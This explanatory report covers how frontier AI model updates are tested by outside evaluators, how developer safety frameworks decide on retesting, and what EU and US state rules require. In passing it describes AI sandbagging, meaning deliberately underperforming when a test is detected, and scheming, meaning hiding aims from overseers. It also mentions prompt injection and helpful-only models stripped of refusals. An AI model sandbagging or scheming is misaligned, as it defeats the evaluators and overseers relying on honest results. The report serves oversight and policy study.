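# Outside Testing of Frontier AI Model Updates Before Release

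## What a model update is and who tests models from outside

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies keep changing these models after release, and every few weeks one of them releases an updated version. An *update*, or point release, is a changed version of an existing model line that has the same name or a slightly higher number, and is usually made by further training the same base model. An *outside tester* (or external evaluator) is a government institute or independent organisation that tests a model it did not build. Outside testers check some updates for dangerous abilities before release, for instance whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A test that an outside tester runs before the public gets the model is a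 *pre-deployment test*.

Outside testers see only some updates. A careful test can take weeks, and by then the developer may have the next version nearly ready. So it matters which updates outsiders see, and how well they can reassess a model that has changed since they last tested it.

### How a model changes while its base stays the same

A company first makes a base model by training a large neural network to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This training is long and costly, so companies try several ways to get a lot out of one base model before they train another.

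The most important kind of change is further training, or post-training. The company shows the network examples of good answers, or sets it tasks such as programming problems and reinforces the attempts that succeed. This changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can make it much more capable. It can also remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which the company post-trains to answer any request, even a harmful one.

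Other changes can leave the weights as they are. Recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the company lets a model reason for longer, the model will solve problems it failed on before. New tools matter at least as much, because a model that can run programs and browse the web can attempt an attack on a server that it could otherwise only describe.

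Safeguards control what the public can get out of a model, and may hardly change what it is able to do. Some are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and others are separate filters that block some requests and answers. A company may loosen safeguards when users complain about needless refusals and tighten them when someone finds a way around them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, adversarial testing shows that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially, and its harmful abilities remain accessible.

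Finally, a company can change the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. An engineer can rewrite it in an afternoon. The effect is usually small compared with that of further training, but not always, because models can be surprisingly sensitive to slight differences in wording.

Version numbers give little idea of how much a model has changed. Each company chooses its own, for commercial as well as technical reasons, and no common rule ties a step such as 5.1 to 5.2 to any measured gain. In October 2024 Anthropic released a considerably stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and the American and British institutes jointly tested this version. A developer may also change the system prompt or loosen a filter without changing the number. One number can cover several reasoning settings that differ widely in strength. A higher whole number does not prove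 that there is a new base model underneath, because developers often keep the details of training private.

During development, a company repeatedly saves the state of the model, and each saved state is called a *checkpoint*. Outside testers who start before the release can only test a checkpoint that already exists, which is often earlier than the one the public will use.

### Who the outside testers are

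There are not many of them. Two belong to governments.

On 14 February 2025, ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* records that the new name reflects the institute's attention to risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech are outside its remit. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. It can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's technical authority on cyber security, an advantage independent testers cannot easily match.

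Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but the centre still evaluates models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for what the department called demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It leads the unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

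By 16 October 2026, the centre was using its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* shows the name in use that day, when the centre published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The likely reason for the change is President Trump's executive order to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The centre's official task seems unchanged, since the remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI". The centre's work from mid-2025 until autumn 2026 carries the name CAISI, so that is the name to look for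 in most of the record.

The independent testers are more specialised:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how much a model can do on its own, including AI research. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model can complete at a given rate of success.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues some aim while hiding it from the people who oversee it.
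- SecureBio works on biological risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses.

Other firms test models on particular subjects. For example, the security company Irregular assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. The Frontier Model Forum calls this whole group of assessors nascent and says the bottleneck is a shortage of people with deep knowledge of both AI evaluation and a field such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Testing each additional update takes more of their time.

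### What an outside test is for

The Forum sorts outside testing into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

*Confirmation* is a check on the developer's own result. The tester may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or review the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion that the model is safe enough. Testers rarely rerun everything and mostly pick results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of the level that would count as dangerous in autonomous AI research, the tests behind that result are worth rerunning. To rerun them, the tester needs a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum concedes that this is often difficult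 to achieve.

Some experiments are hard to rerun because few organisations outside the large companies have the equipment. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could train it further until it reached "High" capability in biology or cyber-attacks, a level defined in OpenAI's own risk rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this training itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method. Over several weeks, the reviewers received outputs and details of the training and sent back recommendations. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had turned down the others. The reviewers influenced the result, but a review like this cannot catch mistakes that show up only when somebody runs the tests.

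The Forum uses *robustness* to mean checking a safety claim by a method that the developer did not use. METR's and Apollo Research's own tests do this, as does adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. Agreement between two unrelated methods is stronger evidence than the same test run twice, because a flaw in the developer's design would not carry over to the outsider's. However, the results are harder to compare because there are no agreed technical standards for these evaluations. When two testers' results differ, it can be hard to tell whether the difference comes from the model or the method.

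*Supplementation* brings in knowledge that the developer lacks. For GPT-5, and for ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model works with a browser and other software, OpenAI gave specialists a helpful-only model and had them try biological scenarios they designed themselves, from start to finish. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a less experienced person. OpenAI wanted to learn how far such a model could carry a motivated novice towards competent laboratory work, which exam questions don't measure.

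An update affects some of this work more than the rest. A judgement about a test's design can still apply if the developer gives the next version the same test. Scores belong to one version with one set of tools and safeguards, so further training or a new tool can make them out of date. A change to the filters can make results from adversarial testing out of date even when the weights stay the same. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviews of a developer's whole safety argument as "point-in-time assessments" that may miss how a system later evolves or degrades.

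### How a voluntary test runs

Outside testing starts with an agreement. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the American government and the industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set the framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company before and after public release. The announcement does not define "major", so it is unclear whether a point release qualifies. The government agreements now in force differ in several respects. Independent testers sign contracts with non-disclosure terms. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or in credits for using its models. Some decline on principle, and no payment depends on what they find.

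Testers normally send requests to the model through an interface and get its answers back, without receiving the weights, which the company keeps as a trade secret. The period in which they can do this before release is the *access window*. By default, OpenAI supplies models that are ready or intended for public release. For tests that it judges to require more, it has provided early checkpoints, shared some of its own results to show where it sees improvement, and agreed to retain none of the tester's data. It has also given testers reduced-safeguards versions, which are copies of the model with weaker refusals or filters.

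Much of the testers' effort then goes into *elicitation*, getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts, because a low score may only mean that the testing was inadequate. The outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, undermining oversight, planning laboratory work and offensive cyber operations. Organisations that tested cyber and biological risks had the model both with and without its safeguards, so they could assess its raw ability and how much of that ability an ordinary user might reach. Several testers could also read the model's chain of thought, which helps them spot sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability because it detects a test.

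The testers report their findings privately to the developer. Under the 2024 agreements, the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. A developer can then fix a fault, add a safeguard or delay the release. If the testing is voluntary, the developer can also release the update anyway. OpenAI describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform its decision about release.

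At release, a developer reports a model's tests and risks in a *system card*, which often summarizes what outsiders found. Testers may publish more themselves, as METR did on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on OpenAI's earlier model o1, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released treat as confidential any model not yet public when the tester proposes to publish, "including versions and snapshots thereof", along with its outputs. If a tester examined a checkpoint in spring and OpenAI released a later one in summer, the tester would still need OpenAI's written approval to publish the spring results. The excerpts also make the terms of the agreement confidential. So if a system card for an update mentions no outside test, it may be that nobody outside the company tested the update, or that somebody did and the results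 have stayed private.

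## How developers decide whether an update is tested again

The developer decides how much testing an update needs before any outside tester sees it. Companies put their rules for this in safety frameworks, which are public documents describing the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do as their models get close to having them. Nearly all the rules about retesting concern the developer's own tests, and outside testing is usually optional.

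### Anthropic: from fixed triggers to a judgement

Until February 2026, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic gave each new model a preliminary assessment to find out whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through a comprehensive one. A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions. The first was an improvement on automated tests in risky subjects equivalent to at least a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The second was six months of accumulated further training and better elicitation, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it could not measure their effect. If a model met neither condition, Anthropic considered no further testing necessary, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge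 of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) records in its list of policy changes that one round of evaluations finished three days late because teams were improving their elicitation. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing teams. It also said the three-month cadence had pushed them to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. That is a fair point, since the same people do both jobs. However, a fixed deadline makes even a three-day lapse easy to recognise.

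Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has neither trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its models that were publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must separately analyse a newly released model only if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy does not define that phrase numerically. Anthropic explains in general terms that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

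None of this obliges Anthropic to have outsiders test an update. Risk Reports include results from external parties "as appropriate", and Anthropic's firmest commitment involving outsiders is to have them review the report itself. It must find at least one outside reviewer if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They examine the report's reasoning, and the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the model.

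### OpenAI: proxy tests at each release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring three kinds of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) at each "covered deployment", so a release triggers testing if it counts as covered. OpenAI noted that reasoning models had made it possible to release better models more often, with less training for each. It wanted "scalable" evaluations that could keep up with this pace, and periodic deeper checks that the scalable ones could be trusted.

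OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more detail on how this works. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The newer document covers models that meet certain legal definitions, and each of these goes through a set of proxy tests before release. A proxy test measures something easier to test than the danger itself. OpenAI fixes in advance the score at which it will suspect that a model has reached a new tier of risk. A score below that level can help rule this out, but reaching it isn't proof, so OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and "resource-intensive third party evaluations".

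OpenAI's framework treats outside testing as one way to check a result and doesn't promise it for each model. If an update scores well below the threshold on the proxy tests, OpenAI has little reason to test further. The company also admits that a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. So the safety margin at the last full test may have been smaller than it seemed, even before the update.

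These rules may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra, its next major model, had neared the framework's critical threshold for cyber-attacks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document dating largely from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to monitoring and safeguards against misuse after release.

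### How firm the promises are across the industry

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these and the frameworks of nine other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

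The part of the study closest to retesting covers continuous monitoring and the comparison of results with preset thresholds. Stelling and colleagues placed it under "risk treatment", where the median score was 21% and the best practices combined would have scored 54%. Those scores also cover safeguards such as information security, so they are only a rough guide to how firmly companies commit to testing again. Scores for risk analysis and evaluation, which include how companies define their thresholds, were lower, with a median of 17% and a score of 39% for the best practices combined.

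Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies hedge their commitments on important decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". This matters for updates because a promise to retest "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. The study gives the score, reasoning and supporting quotations for each company and criterion, so readers can look up the wording behind a particular company's score, such as xAI's.

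The study graded companies on their written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. It also gave more weight to whether a commitment was present than to how good it was. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it 34%, and the new policy does not include the fourfold and six-month triggers.

### The argument that a model is no more capable than one already assessed

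Developers that leave out expensive tests usually argue that the new model can't do anything worse than a model they have already assessed, so the earlier assessment still holds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, is a detailed example. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8 and compares it with two stronger models. Claude Fable 5 is the most capable model Anthropic makes generally available, and Claude Mythos 5 sets the company's capability frontier.

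Anthropic claims that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. It had judged that Fable 5 posed a very low risk from misalignment, found nothing newly worrying in the behaviour of Opus 5, and concluded that the risk from Opus 5 was also very low. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, and the steps in its reasoning are easier to follow.

Anthropic already treats Opus 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies the protections it requires for models with that ability. The remaining question is whether Opus 5 crosses the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

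Anthropic then ran automated tests on several checkpoints and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score among them. On SecureBio's virology questions, Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the models had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and design better ones. Opus 5 did modestly better than Mythos 5, but slightly worse on nearly every measure when both models could learn from earlier graded attempts. On a third test, predicting whether modified viral shells would assemble correctly, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in every condition.

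From those results alone, it would have been hard to call Opus 5 the weaker model. But Anthropic argues that short automated tests miss some of what matters in real research, and it supports this with a small experiment. It asked each model to run a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign on its own, designing 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 had two tries. In one, it gave up on the hardest requirement and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic says Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

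Anthropic concludes from this that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 on novel weapons and so does not cross the threshold. Because the model doesn't advance the frontier, Anthropic skipped the sessions in which experts try to misuse it, the uplift trials (which measure how much a model helps people with a task), and the dedicated chemical weapons testing.

The logic is sound if Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, but the evidence for that is thin. It depends heavily on three runs, one by Mythos 5 and two by Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't done the experiment at scale. The Opus 5 runs also used an early checkpoint. A little more training or a better prompt might fix a tendency to get stuck in self-checking, and Anthropic describes getting the most out of a model as difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because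 Anthropic omitted the expensive tests on the grounds that Opus 5 was weaker, when those tests would have been the best way to find out whether it was.

Among the outside groups involved, Dyno graded the RNA results, SecureBio had built or helped build the virology tests, and UK AISI tested the model's cyber abilities and behaviour. But Anthropic brought in no outside experts to work with the model directly in biology, where the automated scores were closest.

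### How the comparison can fail

Even an accurate comparison can mislead if the developer keeps changing the reference model. In a hypothetical example, a developer must run a full assessment when a model has gained the equivalent of a fourfold rise in effective compute, or when six months have passed. After a full assessment, it releases an update every five weeks, each 1.4 times better than the one before by the same measure.

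| Update | Weeks since full assessment | Gain over previous version | Gain over fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 10 | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| 3 | 15 | 1.4× | 2.7× |
| 4 | 20 | 1.4× | 3.8× |
| 5 | 25 | 1.4× | 5.4× |

If the developer compares each update with its predecessor, no update comes near the threshold, and after 25 weeks the six-month limit has not quite been reached. But the fifth update is more than five times better than the last fully assessed model. A developer that always compares updates with that model will test again at the fifth update. Anthropic's 2025 policy used this comparison. With a three-month limit, the developer would have tested again at the third update.

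Read literally, Anthropic's current policy is weaker on this point. Anthropic compares a newly released model with all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, and system cards count as analyses. Because Anthropic publishes a system card with every release, each update can become part of the baseline for the next, and the five updates in the table might never require a separate analysis. Anthropic must cover all its public models in a Risk Report at least every six months, which limits how far changes can build up between analyses. But the policy lets it rely on automated tests in those reports too.

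Opus 5 made significant gains over Opus 4.8 on the biological and chemical tests, but little or no gain over Mythos 5. Only the comparison with Mythos 5 supports skipping the expensive tests. Yet Anthropic calls Fable 5 its most capable general-access model, which implies that fewer people can use Mythos 5. Two equally capable models pose different risks if one is open to everybody and the other to a small group. Comparing only their capabilities leaves out this difference in access, as well as the safeguards on the more open model.

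Further training might also make a model more willing to deceive its users or help with harmful requests while barely changing its scores on capability tests. Anthropic's trigger for released models refers to capability, so such a change wouldn't require a separate analysis. The equivalent rule for models used only inside the company is broader because it refers to risk. Anthropic tested the behaviour of Opus 5 anyway. The model cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested, but made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 did. Knowing that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 would not have revealed either result.

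Safeguards can also change. Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it will look for vulnerabilities in source code for users at every level of access. Anthropic's reason is that this helps defenders, and the model still refuses to search compiled programs, which attackers do more often. That may well be the right decision, but it gives the public a kind of help that Fable 5 restricted.

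Anthropic chooses the reference model and the tests, weighs the results and determines whether a gain is significant. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, so an employee who thought a comparison was wrong could object. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. Nobody outside the company has to test the model before Anthropic declares that it is no more capable than the last one.

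### The case for exempting small updates

Developers have good reasons not to repeat every test for each update. Uplift trials and expert sessions are slow and expensive, and they need people with rare skills. Anthropic says it may omit them for models that don't advance the frontier because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. If a model is clearly weaker than one that has already been through a trial, another trial would probably reveal little. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations also allow a developer to cover a broad category of models in a single analysis instead of producing a new one for each release.

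Delaying an update can also harm safety. When someone finds a new way around a model's filters, the developer needs to retrain and replace them quickly. Anthropic's plans for its safeguards included a rapid-response procedure for this, with its own testing of the new filters. If every such fix had to wait a couple of weeks for an outside test, attackers could keep using the workaround in the meantime. A whole new model can also be safer than the one it replaces. Opus 5 resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, better than Opus 4.8 did. A long delay would have left customers with the more vulnerable model.

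This is a strong case for letting developers patch filters without asking anyone, and a reasonable one for skipping another uplift trial when a model is clearly weaker. It is less convincing when the new model might be stronger. Developers then use cheap automated tests to decide whether the expensive ones are necessary, and in the biological tests of Opus 5, the automated results mostly put it level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead.

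## What laws and codes require when a model is modified

Under the company frameworks, the developer decides whether an update needs another test. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed rules that limit this freedom. To find out whether outsiders tested a particular update, a reader can check whether each set of rules imposes any duty for a point release, whether it requires an outsider to test the release, and whether the developer must tell anyone if no outsider did.

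Only the European rules can require an outside test of a particular update, and they have a broad exemption. The state laws mainly require developers to publish what they did.

### How the EU treats a changed model

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to evaluate such models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

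The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with the large training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model, and the duty to assess its risks continues throughout. This makes it hard for a company to argue that an update needs no fresh assessment because it is only an old model with a new number, or that the old commitments no longer apply because the update is a new model.

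A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if its additional training uses more than a third of the original computation. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that this threshold never applies to the original provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer could therefore use more computation on post-training than on the base model and still have the same model. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

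The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail what a company with a systemic-risk model should do about safety and security. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Other companies must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

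Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and more computation when the model answers, which together cover most point releases. If the signatory deliberately made the change and intends to release it, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report first. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

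The developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. If it decides the change isn't, it only has to run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training. For a company's most capable models, the Code limits how far such changes can build up by requiring an updated report at least every six months. A developer can skip that report if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

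### When the EU Code requires an outside test

A signatory must normally have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and must not depend financially on the developer. A paid contract probably doesn't break that rule by itself, but an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer might struggle to meet it.

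The evaluators must also get adequate access, information and time. For most tests, the Code puts adequate time at 20 business days or more, but it is less precise about access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make the requirement more precise, and suggests that the lowest might be enough for a minor update. At that level, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, but learn little about how the developer built it. If developers adopt this proposal, the outside test of an update may be shallower than that of the original model.

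The duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. One applies when a developer looks early for a qualified evaluator but can't appoint one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer may continue without an outside test, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some updates come only about four weeks apart, so the search would have to begin before the update was finished. Since there are few qualified evaluators, this exception could apply quite often.

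The larger exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The developer must know the reference model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference must also have been through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

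- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for instance in tools or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

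The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors. It applies the test to each risk separately, so an update might need outside testing for cyber-attacks but not for biological weapons.

Anthropic's case for skipping expensive biological tests of Opus 5 shows how strict the second condition could be. Opus 5 mostly matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the short automated tests. To use the Code's exemption with Mythos 5 as the reference, a developer in this position would have to argue that the higher scores were within the margin of error or made no material difference to the risk. It could argue this, but the benchmarks alone wouldn't settle the question.

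The third condition also covers the difference in access between a restricted model and one open to everyone. The Code treats how a company releases and distributes a model as a possible source of risk, so the developer should consider wider access even if the two models' scores are equal.

The Code is less clear about a long series of updates. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, which normally includes outside testing, but the Code doesn't specify whether an update exempted from outside testing can be the reference for the next one. If it can, the baseline could move with each release, as under Anthropic's current policy, and no outsider would have to test the accumulated gains. If it can't, each update has to be compared with a version that went through the whole process. The second reading fits better with the Code's instruction to interpret its rules in light of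 their purpose. But under that reading too, a model on the market before July 2025 can be a reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Because the requirement covers the most capable version, it should continue to apply as the model is updated. A developer normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, whereas OpenAI's published contract terms require its approval before a tester publishes confidential results. A "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt from the access requirement too.

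If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must explain in the Model Report which exception applied. The AI Office therefore learns why there was no outside test, but the public may not. Developers need to publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the Code doesn't list outside testing among the things the summary must cover. No published summary is necessary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

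### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a transparency report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can serve as the report.

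*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. The law sets no numerical threshold, so each developer chooses its own criterion. This is weaker than a fixed threshold, but it lets outsiders compare the published criterion with what the company does. The comparison won't reveal much if the criterion is as vague as "significantly more capable".

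SB 53 doesn't require a developer to use outside testers. The developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its transparency report must describe how far they were involved. If no outsider tested a substantially modified model, an honest summary of third-party involvement would have to make that clear. But the law doesn't explicitly require the report to say so, and a developer might argue that it can leave the subject out. If an update doesn't substantially modify the model, the developer doesn't have to publish anything.

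An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law does not include them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the obligations in Illinois's bill as closely aligned with those in California and New York. New York therefore probably requires the same as California, which is a public report for a substantial modification but no outside testing. This inference relies on a law firm's general description, and a difference in the wording of one definition could change the result for a particular update.

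Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring a transparency report before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, much as in California. The act also requires an audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028, for developers whose revenue in the preceding year was over $500 million.

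The act requires a developer to hire a third party each year to "perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The auditor checks whether the company met its legal duties and doesn't have to test any model, much like the procedural review that Anthropic already commissions. The audit could still affect updates. An auditor might find that a developer released an update without publishing a report, even though the update met the developer's own criteria for a substantial modification. By then, the update might have been in use for months or already been replaced.

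Two other California bills concern assessors. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers that volunteered. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Either bill could make it easier to find a credible assessor, but neither linked outside testing to the release of an update.

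### One update under each set of rules

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. In March 2028, a large developer that has signed the EU Code releases version 7.2 of its model. Version 7.2 has the same base model as version 7.1 but more post-training on programming and security tasks. It solves 60% of the tasks in the developer's own cyber tests, up from 40%, and its biology scores haven't changed. The developer has tested it only in-house.

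| Rules | Does the update trigger a duty? | Must an outsider test it? | Must anyone learn that no outsider did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, for signatories | Yes, a new assessment and an updated Model Report before release | For cyber-attacks, yes, unless an exception applies; for biology, probably not | The AI Office, with the reason; not necessarily the public |
| EU AI Act, if the developer had not signed | Yes, the continuing duty to assess and reduce risks | Not explicitly | The AI Office, if it requests the documentation |
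| California SB 53 | Yes, if it counts as a substantial modification | No | The public, through the transparency report, if the duty applies |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably the same as California | No | Probably the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California, plus the annual audit | No | The public, as in California; an auditor may also find out later |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, as proposed | No | No | No |

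Under the Code, version 7.1 can't be the reference model for cyber-attacks because version 7.2 scores much higher. If the developer already sells a larger model that solves 65% of the same tasks and has completed the full assessment, it might use that model as the reference and skip the outside test, provided version 7.2 has similar tools, safeguards and availability. The biology exemption is easier to justify because the biology scores haven't changed, but the developer would still have to consider whether better programming skills could help someone with biological work.

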